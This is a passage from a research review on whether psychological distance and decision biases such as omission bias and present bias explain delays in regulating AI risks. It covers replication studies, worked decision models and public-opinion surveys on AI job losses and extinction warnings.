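These results suggest that, if participants in the card and marble experiments stated in advance how large a sample they wanted, distance may have affected their plans more than the amount of evidence they would have used. Similarly, a legislature or company that writes down what evidence it will require before acting on an AI risk might require more than its members would if they saw the evidence arrive piece by piece. Klein and O'Brien mention policymakers among the people who must set such thresholds in advance, but did not study any. They also expect people to gather more evidence when the stakes are very high, but left open whether people would also predict needing more.

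### The multilab replication

The evidence that distance makes people think abstractly once looked strong, but most of the studies were small, and researchers had rarely tried to replicate them. Soderberg, Callahan and Kochersberger (2015), in *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, combined the results of many studies and found support for a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction, and a similar-sized effect on the judgments and behavior that are supposed to follow from abstract thinking.

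Calderon and colleagues therefore organized a much larger test, with 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. The 11,775 participants had an average age of 22, and most were students; 69% were women. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an experiment on one kind of distance (time, space, social relation or likelihood), and then to its near or distant version.

All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form, the most common measure of abstraction in this research. For each everyday activity on the form, people choose between a description of how a person does it and a description of why. Locking a door, for example, is either "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract "why" descriptions they choose.

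In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing the activities tomorrow or next year. For space, they imagined doing them in a new apartment near their own city or in a distant city in the same country. In Sweden, this meant just outside Gothenburg or near Kiruna, more than 1,200 kilometers away. For social distance, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities of Hannah, a 26-year-old with similar interests, or Paul, a 44-year-old with whom she had little in common. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend move if the friend got a job, and were told the chance of the friend getting it was either 95% or 5%.

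The effect size, d, is the difference between the distant and near groups, measured in standard deviations. A positive d means the distant group chose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Abstract choices, near | Abstract choices, distant | Effect (d) | Effect in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
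| Social | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 | No suitable original |
| Likelihood | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 | No suitable original |

An effect of 0.92 would mean that the average person in the distant group thought more abstractly than 82% of the near group. With an effect of 0.08, the figure would be 53%, where 50% means no difference between the groups. The effects of space and likelihood were too small to distinguish from zero.

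Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but a flaw in the form explains this. The abstract descriptions tend to sound more positive than the concrete ones, and people prefer positive descriptions of someone who resembles them. Once Calderon and colleagues took this into account, the effect was 0.006.

The same correction slightly raised the effect of time, to 0.12. Time is therefore the only distance for which the experiments gave the theory some support. But of the 19 activities, five showed a clear effect in the predicted direction and five showed one in the opposite direction.

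The earlier studies had almost no chance of detecting effects this small. Detecting an effect of 0.08 reliably takes about 4,900 participants, but the typical earlier study had 70, and the original experiment on time had 32. A study of that size can reach statistical significance only if its estimated effect is large, whatever the true effect is. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published effects will be much larger than the real ones.

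### Other replications and reanalyses

Other large tests have mostly had similar results. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already run two close replications of experiments on likelihood, with 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals. Neither replication found that people think more abstractly about unlikely events.

The multilab study relied on one measure, so its results might reflect a problem with the form more than with the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a broader test. Researchers drew 20 published studies at random and repeated them with samples 2.5 times as large, totaling 6,513 participants. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation of less than 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2. If the 20 studies represent the literature, the result is statistically compatible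 with up to a quarter of such studies replicating. The abstract does not list the studies, so it is unclear how many measured behavior and whether the card and marble experiments were among them.

Researchers can also correct the published results for missing studies. According to Calderon and colleagues, Maier and colleagues did this in a 2024 preprint that reanalyzed Soderberg and colleagues' data. The corrected effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results than studies with such small samples should have produced.

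The method that Maier and colleagues used can underestimate real effects, according to Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*. The method averages several statistical models, including one that assumes no effect, and this can pull the estimate down. A corrected estimate near zero therefore does not by itself show that there is no effect.

The same blog, Replication Index, is critical of the theory. Its *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) analyzed 3,970 test results from 200 articles and estimated that only about 14% of all the tests researchers had run would have been statistically significant. At that rate, up to 31% of the significant results in print could be false positives, though the uncertainty around that estimate extended to 67%. These figures are a rough guide because the analysis included tests unrelated to the theory. The post also correctly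 predicted, before data collection began, that the multilab study would find effects below 0.2.

The best evidence for the theory comes from *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood. They registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 485 students, using the same form as the multilab study. Students spent a minute imagining their life either one day or one year later. Those who imagined life a year ahead chose 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined the next day. The effect size was 0.28, about half the earlier estimate of 0.50 for time but more than three times the multilab result.

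These two results overlap once statistical uncertainty is taken into account. The true effect could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.46 according to Sánchez and colleagues, and from almost zero to 0.16 according to the multilab study, so an effect of 0.10 to 0.16 would fit both. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 study in which 897 people thought slightly less abstractly about the more distant future. On balance, distance in time probably has a small effect on how people answer the form, at least when they take time to imagine the future.

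### The reply from the theory's defenders

Defenders of the theory published a detailed reply to the multilab study *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, arguing that it fell short of established research standards. They say that many participants were inattentive and that some were not native speakers of the language in which they took part. They also say that some translations lost the original meaning, and that the descriptions of near and distant situations were confusing, too weak, or mixed up with how pleasant the situations were. In their view, the checks on whether participants had perceived the distance did not test what the experiments had used.

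The defenders also point to recent large, preregistered studies that support the theory. They reanalyzed some of the multilab data and ran a new replication, and report that both showed an effect of time on abstraction. They say there is good reason to expect this effect, because abstract features change less over distance than details do. For example, someone planning next year's holiday can be fairly sure of wanting a rest, but not of which train to catch.

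The data help answer some of these objections. Excluding the roughly 17% of participants who failed a question about the instructions barely changed any of the four effects, although the effect of time was then no longer distinguishable from zero. If some laboratories had poor translations or many non-native speakers, results should have differed between laboratories, but Calderon and colleagues found no more variation than chance would produce, and no sign that country or language mattered. They had also asked laboratories to have someone independently translate each text back into English.

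The objection about the checks is stronger. Calderon and colleagues asked each participant to judge the distance in an experiment they had not taken part in. A participant might read an explanation of temporal distance and then rate how close or distant "tomorrow" felt. People rated next year as more distant than tomorrow, but this shows only that they understood the words, not that next year felt distant while they were choosing between "securing the house" and "putting a key in the lock". Variation between laboratories would not reveal a weakness they all shared, either. Sánchez and colleagues found a larger effect after a minute of imagining, which is consistent with this objection, though their study differed in other ways too.

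The reanalysis and the new replication both concern time. If the defenders are right about them, people think more abstractly about events that are further away in time, but similar effects of space, social relation and likelihood still lack support from large studies. This matters for AI because much of the disagreement is about likelihood. People may think more abstractly about an AI catastrophe in 2060 than about one in 2027, but that doesn't mean they think more abstractly about a 1% risk than about a 50% risk.

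A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, raises further questions about design and measurement, and recommends revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the form covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction, and that a modified version may produce larger and more reliable effects of time. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* describes a method in which the same people consider both near and distant events, so that differences between groups cannot obscure the effect. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either commentary.

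### What this implies for evidence-seeking

The multilab study by Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly, and deliberately did not test its effects on behavior. No participant gathered information or made a decision with consequences, so the results cannot show that Halamish and Liberman's findings with cards and marbles were wrong. But they do weaken the theory's explanation that distance leads people to take larger samples by making them think more abstractly.

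If distance affected the size of the sample people want only through abstraction, the effect would be tiny. For example, if distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations and abstraction has a correlation of 0.3 with desired sample size, distance would increase the desired sample by 0.024 standard deviations. A researcher would need more than 50,000 participants to detect this reliably. The correlation is invented, but even a perfect one would leave an effect of only 0.08 standard deviations. The effect could be larger if the form doesn't measure the kind of abstraction that matters. But the form does detect some changes in abstraction, since scores rose by 1.42 standard deviations in earlier tests when researchers directly asked people to think abstractly.

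Halamish and Liberman's finding may instead be real but have a different cause, such as people's experience that distant decisions leave more time, or a feeling of responsibility toward a friend. The cause would matter in practice. If abstract thinking makes legislators want more evidence about AI, describing the harms in concrete detail should make them want less evidence. If they want more evidence because they believe they have plenty of time, a detailed description would do little, and a credible estimate of how long they have would be more useful.

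The finding may also not be real. All five experiments succeeded, but even good experiments sometimes miss a real effect. If each had an 80% chance of detecting it, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. If each had a 50% chance, that would happen about 3% of the time. Five successes therefore suggest either that the experiments were large enough for the effect they were measuring or that researchers left out some unsuccessful ones. The abstract doesn't give enough information to tell which. The audit's result is a reason to be cautious about any single unreplicated paper from this literature.

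Replications of the theory's other predictions about judgment have given mixed results. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four large studies that tested whether people judge distant acts more harshly or more favorably than near ones. Distance in time had no systematic effect, but the result for social distance matched the original. Calderon and colleagues also cite *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation* (McCarthy, 2018), a replication across several laboratories, among the attempts that found either no significant effect or the opposite of the original one.

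Nobody appears to have published a replication of the card and marble experiments. The claim that distance makes people seek more evidence therefore depends mainly on one paper from 2017, with indirect support from the work on exploration. Founders of the theory worked on both. This is too little support for using distance to explain why a legislature or a company asks for more evidence about AI, especially when real uncertainty or a lack of votes would be a simpler explanation.

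A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could ask people to decide about a safeguard against an AI harm that is due either next year or in 20 years, and charge them for each piece of evidence they look at. By keeping the harm, its probability and the quality of the evidence the same, researchers could calculate the best amount of evidence to buy and see whether distance moves people toward or away from that amount. They would also need to let participants keep looking until they were satisfied, because people's plans may overstate how much evidence they will use. About 800 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably, and a much smaller effect would have little practical importance.

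## How gathering evidence turns into putting off a decision

People who put off a decision to learn more sometimes never make it, whether the decision is near or distant. They may find the options hard to compare, wait for information that should not matter, dislike causing harm, or keep expecting to act next time. Researchers have studied these explanations with shoppers, students and medical staff, but not with people deciding about AI. Some of the evidence has held up much better than the rest.

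### Hard choices between good options

People can find it harder to choose between two good options than to accept a single one. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir argued that this kind of conflict makes people more likely to put off a choice or look for new alternatives. In their best-known experiment, participants imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. When the shop offered one bargain, a popular Sony for $99, 34% said they would wait until they had learned more about the various models. When it also offered a top-quality Aiwa for $169, 46% said they would wait. When the second player was instead clearly worse than the Sony, only 24% said they would wait.

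Someone who would rather buy the Sony player than wait should not switch to waiting just because the shop adds another good player. The switch could still be reasonable, though, because a second bargain may be a sign that good deals are common and worth looking around for.

The effect of decision conflict on deferral is now in doubt. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reported 40 replications with 26,703 participants. Some repeated the original experiments, and others tested the same idea in new ways. They concluded that researchers have yet to find a robust link between conflict and deferral. These experiments therefore no longer give much support to the idea that the number of competing AI bills explains the delay in Congress.

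People may put off a decision more because it is important than because the choice is difficult. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) describes seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when they lost something by waiting and regardless of how much the options conflicted. High stakes often justify more thought, but they can also make delay harmful, and people who wait out of habit whenever a decision feels important don't take that harm into account.

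People and institutions can defer a decision without wanting to. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia built a model that assumes people defer a choice if they have not made it by a certain time, according to Medical Xpress (2016). In this sense, a legislature defers a question if its session ends while members are still comparing bills, even if every member wanted a law.

### Waiting for information that should not matter

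In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, Bastardi and Shafir (1998) tested whether people wait for information that should not change their decision and then let it sway them. They asked 140 students whether they would register for an interesting course after learning that a less popular professor would teach it, and 82% said yes. In another group, everyone said they would register if the excellent regular professor taught it. Who taught the course should therefore have mattered to only about 18% of students. But when 149 other students could wait a day to find out who would teach, 56% chose to wait. After learning that it would be the less popular professor, almost half of those who had waited did not register.

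Bastardi and Shafir found the same pattern in other decisions. In each case, one group knew the relevant facts from the start, and the other could either wait to learn them or decide without them. The last column of the table includes everyone in the second group, whether or not they waited. The choices in the last two rows had real consequences.

| Choice | Waited for the information | Made this choice, knowing from the start | Made this choice, with the option to wait |
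|---|---|---|---|
| Turn down the course with the less popular professor | 56% | 18% | 29% |
| Reject a college applicant with a B average | 74% | 43% | 54% |
| Approve a mortgage for someone with a $5,000 unpaid debt | 75% | 29% | 56% |
| Turn down a half-price CD player after a $90 repair bill | 69% | 9% | 45% |
| Stay out of a raffle whose winner pays $30 for a tape player | 32% | 43% | 77% |
| Reject an offer of $2 out of $10, leaving both players with nothing | 43% | 20% | 35% |

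People who waited to learn the size of a mortgage applicant's debt seem to have assumed that the answer must count either for or against approving the loan. Among those waiting to hear whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000, 72% approved the loan on learning that it was $5,000, which was good news by comparison. When the possibilities were $1,000 and $5,000, the same $5,000 debt was bad news, and only 29% of those who waited approved the loan.

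The researchers considered whether merely mentioning an unknown repair bill had made it seem relevant. When the story of the CD player raised the uncertainty and settled it before asking for a decision, 25% turned the player down, compared with 9% of those who knew about the bill from the start. This explains only part of the effect, because 45% of people who could choose to wait for the answer turned the player down. When people could instead postpone the purchase because the shops had already closed, as many postponed as before, but only 23% of the whole group turned the player down. People seem to have given the answer extra weight because they had waited in order to find it out.

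The raffle is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. It involved 45 students and, judging by the percentages, only about seven of them waited. In the group that did not yet know the price, 54% declined at once, even though the price might have been as low as $10. Only 43% declined when they knew it was $30, so waiting can't explain the whole difference. The game with the $2 offer had 133 players and is better evidence, but its result was barely statistically significant.

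Medical staff respond in a similar way. *The beguiling pursuit of more information* (Redelmeier, 2001) reports surveys of 1,206 nurses, urologists and physicians. According to Princeton University, in one scenario 65% of dialysis nurses were willing to donate a kidney to a relative if they had first decided to take a compatibility test, but only 44% if they knew from the start that they were suitable. Here the search for information made people more willing to act. Shafir also worked on these surveys, so they are not an independent check.

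A full independent replication of the 1998 experiments would be valuable. Clearer Thinking's *Report #9* describes a successful replication of the related finding that people value useless information more when researchers have assigned it to them. This result supports the idea that such information attracts people, but the study did not test whether waiting for it changes their decisions.

In the worked example from decision theory, the government should act regardless of what the study finds, because the study is right only 60% of the time. If the government makes the mistake of waiting for the study and letting the result decide, its expected loss is 1.16 (0.36 from false alarms and 0.80 from missed hazards). Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.9, so waiting is worse even if the delay itself does no harm.

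### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Many people judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from a failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children through side effects. Requiring the vaccine saves lives as long as it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. But 23% of the students would not accept any deaths from the vaccine, and only 9% would accept nine or more.

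In their next experiment, Ritov and Baron found that students became less willing to support a vaccination law when they knew that nobody could get some of the relevant information. On average, students would support the law if the vaccine killed no more than 5.75 in 10,000 children. This limit fell to 4.63 when they were told that all the deaths would occur among 100 susceptible children in every 10,000, whom no available test could identify, even though the overall risk was the same. It fell to 3.13 when Ritov and Baron explained that the susceptible children had a high level of a certain chemical in their bodies.

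Students were less willing to vaccinate when they didn't know which children were susceptible to the vaccine, but not knowing which children were susceptible to the flu made no clear difference to their willingness to leave children unvaccinated. Fewer than 30 students took part, but Ritov and Baron found the same asymmetry in a further experiment with 30 others.

A government with this bias would need a hazard to be more probable before acting. If people accept only 5.75 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from a disease, they are treating harm from acting as about 1.7 times as bad as harm from not acting. In the worked example, that weight raises the threshold for action from 4.8% to 8.0%, so a government that puts the probability at 10% would still act. The weight implied by the 3.13 deaths would raise the threshold to 13.8%, and the same government would not act. These weights come from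 students thinking about vaccines, so the calculation only illustrates how a reminder of missing evidence could change a decision.

Critics have argued that questions about dead children and vaccines are too unusual to reveal a general bias, and that the effect may appear only when people compare an action and an omission side by side. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) addressed both objections by repeating an experiment from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). In one story, a tennis player wants his rival to eat a salad dressing that will make the rival ill. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the rival orders it. Each of the 313 participants read only one ending, and those who read that he recommended the dressing rated him almost half a standard deviation more immoral than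 those who read that he said nothing.

People tend to judge others more harshly for harmful actions than for equally harmful inaction, but the evidence that this bias affects decisions is weaker. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and some tests suggested that unfavorable results were missing from the literature.

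People may also avoid action because they expect others to blame them for it, as *The omission strategy* argues. If so, a legislator who fears voters' blame could postpone an AI law without thinking that harm from a bad law is worse than harm from having no law. More evidence would help such a legislator only if it changed whom voters would blame.

A legislature acts by passing a law, and an AI company acts by releasing a model. Omission bias could therefore delay both regulation and deployment, including the deployment of a model that would save lives.

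### Always about to act

In February, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. But when April 1 arrives, most people would put the work off until April 15. Living Economics' *Doing It Now or Later* uses this example to introduce present bias, the theory that people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately.

The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, model a person who must do a task exactly once. Suppose that doing it now costs c, and that this cost grows by a fraction g each period. A person with present bias multiplies all future costs by β, a number below 1. Doing the task now feels as if it costs c, and doing it next period feels as if it costs β(1 + g)c. The benefit comes later in either case, so it drops out of the comparison. Someone who expects to do the task next time will therefore delay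 whenever

β(1 + g) < 1

With β = 0.7, delaying looks better than acting as long as the cost grows by less than 43% a period. If it grows by 30%, each delay appears to save 9%, because 0.7 × 1.3 is 0.91. The next period, the person makes the same comparison and delays again. After six delays, the task costs almost five times its original cost. Duke University's *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) defines procrastination in this model as waiting when an otherwise equally patient person without present bias would act.

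Delay may also cause harm that people feel only later. If each period of delay does harm worth a fraction d of the original cost of acting, the first delay occurs whenever β(1 + g + d) < 1. With β = 0.7 and a constant cost of acting, a legislature could let a hazard do harm worth up to about 43% of that cost in every period and still prefer acting in the next period to acting now.

The delay is endless only if people keep believing, wrongly, that they will act next time. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people with this belief naive, and those who correctly predict their own behavior sophisticated. Suppose again that β is 0.7 and the cost grows by 30% each period. A sophisticated person then delays at most once. They wait if they expect to act next period. But if they foresee another delay after that, the alternative to acting now is acting two periods from now, at a cost of 1.69c. That feels like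 1.18c, which is more than the cost of acting now, so they act now.

A naive person facing a firm deadline acts at the last possible moment, so a closer deadline limits the damage from delay. But the deadline must be hard to move. If a legislature can easily extend it, the legislature faces the same choice as before and will probably make the same mistake.

Committing in advance works because β applies to both options while both are in the future. In February, with β = 0.7, the seven hours of work feel like 4.9 and the eight hours feel like 5.6, so the person prefers April 1. When April 1 comes, the seven hours feel like the full 7 and the eight hours still feel like 5.6, so the person prefers to wait. A promise made in February will therefore hold only if breaking it carries a penalty worth more than 1.4 hours of work if it comes immediately, or more than two hours if it comes later. An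 AI company's if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated step if stated evidence appears, is also made before the step is due and also needs a large enough penalty to hold. Naive people see little need for such promises, because they expect to do the work anyway.

Present bias could postpone a law, but it can also make people act too soon when the reward is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that being aware of one's own bias makes this worse, because people who know they will not hold out for the best moment have less reason to wait. A company with β = 0.7 would release a model today for immediate revenue even if one more period of testing would make the release worth 40% more.

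The model describes one person, while a legislature has many members who come and go. But passing a law can still mean immediate difficulties for those members, such as long negotiations and angry opponents, for benefits that arrive years later. Commissioning another study is much easier, and lets them sincerely promise to act when the study is done.

### Which explanations depend on distance

Only present bias depends by definition on distance in time. In the simple model, people discount everything after the present by the same amount, so a catastrophe 50 years away gets the same weight as one five years away. Any difference between the two would have to come from ordinary discounting. People delay because the cost of acting is immediate, so a law whose costs begin in two years should be easier to pass than one whose costs begin at once, however distant the harm is.

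Omission bias may depend on how close the decision-maker is to the people affected, but the evidence is mixed. Ritov and Baron found no significant difference between decisions about one's own child and about a law for all children. Scientific American describes a larger online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5% chance of doing so. Those who decided as a parent, a doctor or a medical director were more likely to choose the vaccine than those who decided for themselves. Deciding for others, as legislators do, may therefore weaken the bias.

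People can feel torn between options and seek useless information even when a decision is near. Students in Bastardi and Shafir's raffle waited about 45 minutes to learn the price, and their other participants expected to wait no more than a few days. If Halamish and Liberman are right that people want larger samples before distant decisions, distance might also make people seek more useless information. Their experiments could not test this because the cards and marbles they used provided useful evidence.

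### How an observer could tell the difference

Procrastinators and careful investigators can both commission studies and promise to decide later. An observer can start to tell them apart by asking, before the evidence arrives, which results would lead to which decisions. Bastardi and Shafir quote the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a businessman considering buying property before a presidential election. He asks himself whether he would buy if the Republican won, and whether he would if the Democrat won. He would in both cases, so he buys without waiting.

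People who wait for useless information often go on to use it, which makes the wait seem worthwhile, so asking them afterwards whether the information was needed would not work. The members of the select committee on AI that Senator Gallego proposed could avoid this problem by writing down beforehand which findings would make them support mandatory licensing of new models. If no finding would, the committee is of no use for that decision, though it may be useful for others, such as how to design a kill switch.

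Naming a result is not enough if nobody can obtain it, as with the test for susceptible children. The decision-maker should also say when they expect the result and what they will do if it does not arrive. A new discovery can justify an extension, but repeated extensions without a new reason suggest procrastination. The evidence required should also be open to revision, because Klein and O'Brien found that people tend to overestimate how much they will need.

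An observer can also ask whether the decision-maker would repeal the same measure if it were already in force. Someone who would neither adopt nor repeal it on the same evidence is favoring the status quo. That may be reasonable if changing the law takes a lot of money or effort. If it doesn't, something other than missing evidence is probably delaying the decision.

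## How the public and officials respond to near and distant AI risks

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the date in forecasts of job losses. The date made almost no difference to the policies people supported. If people neglect AI risks because the harm seems far off, an earlier date should make them more worried and more willing to support a remedy. The experiment appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing how distance affects decisions about AI.

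### Forecasts of job losses

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported measures such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

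Earlier dates generally did not increase worry or support for any of these measures. Together, the three forecast groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that when each group was analyzed separately, only the people who had read the 2060 forecast were significantly more worried about job loss.

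Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date in the next few years. This is plausible, since someone whose job had barely changed by March 2024 could easily doubt that a machine would be doing it by 2026. If so, a nearer date would make the harm more pressing for those who believe the forecast, but fewer people would believe it. The experiment did not test whether people found the forecasts credible, so this remains a guess.

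Chance could also explain the result. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations but not a smaller one. A small effect could easily be statistically significant in one group and not in another. The result also does not show that the 2060 group was more worried than the 2026 group, because each was compared with people who had read no timeline.

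The forecasts also did little to change when participants expected job losses. Someone who read "2026" could still expect automation in the 2040s. The experiment therefore shows that announcing an early date has little effect, but not that people who expect an early harm respond like those who expect a late one. Support for a policy also does not imply urgency, since a person who expects job losses in 2060 can support retraining and see no reason to start soon.

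### Making a risk feel closer

A personal story may change how people respond to a distant risk when giving them a date does not. *The As-If Machine* tested such stories in two experiments, about science funding and satellite attacks rather than AI risks. In the first, with 1,007 participants, some people spent about six minutes using an AI system to write about their own life in a future where cuts to training grants meant they had to wait 14 months for a specialist. In the second, with 894 participants, some wrote about a satellite cyberattack that disrupted their day. Others read an expert-written story on the same topic, or used the AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

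The table below gives the effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

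Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but compared with readers of the expert's story, participants changed their attitudes more than three times as much on satellites as on science funding. The researchers attribute this difference to people already having settled views about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's attitudes toward it. Participants who knew little about science funding shifted by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the expert's story, while those who knew more hardly shifted. But the researchers did not vary how settled people's views were, and they measured attitudes only immediately after the task.

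These experiments also bear on Menon and Zhang's suggestion about credibility. Some participants found the satellite story implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common than in the science funding experiment, but attitudes changed more. A forecast that some people find hard to believe can therefore still change opinion on average, at least when it is told as a story about their own lives. Participants also complained that the story described the disruption without explaining how policy could prevent it. A vivid story about losing one's job to AI could likewise leave people more worried but no clearer about which law would help.

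Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute concluded in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) that most people already see climate change as real, current and close to home. They questioned campaigners' long-standing efforts to make it feel closer, which assume that people do too little because it seems far away. They also found mixed evidence on whether seeing climate change as close leads to action. In the study of Puerto Rican farmers after Hurricane Maria, for example, most felt able and motivated to adapt, but half had adopted none of the practices in the survey, and how distant climate change felt to them did not predict adoption.

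People who have lived through extreme weather report stronger belief in climate change, as *The As-If Machine* notes, but experiments that try to make a risk feel closer have had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behavior. Menon and Zhang see their result as part of this pattern. The comparison with climate fits some AI risks better than others. Scams and job losses, like floods and heatwaves, can happen to people or to someone they know. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so it may feel more distant than climate change, and making it feel close may be harder.

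### Extinction warnings and present harms

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract from the harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing.

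Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

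In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, partly because the question asked only about the next ten years. Someone who feared extinction in 2050 could still call it unlikely within that period. More surprisingly, participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. People who see extinction and misinformation as equally serious have no reason to set a lower action threshold for extinction. But participants could not show on a ten-point scale that they thought one harm was a thousand times worse than another, so they may have seen a larger difference than they could record.

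Individuals can worry about near and distant AI risks at once more easily than institutions can work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that distant risks distract individuals from near ones, but notes that the result doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature with four days left in its session may have to choose which AI bill to debate, even if every member is concerned about both kinds of harm.

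Extinction warnings may still be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

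Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the abstract and distant nature of existential risk. But messages about jobs and extinction also differ in how believable and familiar they are, and the test did not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of distance. The method also only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it does not show how many people any of them would persuade to contact their representative. Several of the researchers work for organizations that advocate public engagement on AI, and the paper recommends a campaign strategy. This does not invalidate the ranking, but an independent test with more messages on each theme would be useful.

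People also act less often than they say they will. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and invited them to sign a real petition about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% did.

In the same survey, some participants read a fictitious political speech that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. Among those who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced speech, which described the future as uncertain, with possible gains and losses, raised it by 4 points. Hearing that the outcome was uncertain did not seem to make people want politicians to wait.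 But the balanced speech also promised policies to protect workers, so the uncertainty alone may not have caused the increase.

The optimistic and balanced speeches made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues think this could help explain why parties have avoided the issue, since talking about it wins them few active supporters. They also suggest that parties may think it is too early to commit while AI's effects are so uncertain. They did not survey politicians, so the evidence for this second explanation is indirect.

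### When the public expects advanced AI

Survey results differ on whether the public thinks advanced AI is near or far away. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Only 28.4% thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, and those who did typically expected it to take more than 20 years. In a 2023 US survey reported in Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, the median estimate was two years until AI had "general intelligence" and five years until superintelligence.

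Swedes and Americans probably do not differ this much. The Swedish question described AI and robots that could do every kind of job, including physical work, while the US survey asked about "general intelligence", which someone who has just tried a chatbot could interpret in many ways. The answers within each survey are also hard to reconcile. In Sweden, more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected AI to match humans at every job. In the US survey, the median predicted date for human-level AI was three years later than for general intelligence, although experts often treat the two as roughly the same.

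Such answers are weak evidence of how distant AI risks feel to the public. If the American answers roughly reflect what people believed, many thought advanced AI was closer than experts did, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In that case, distance would not explain well why there is no law.

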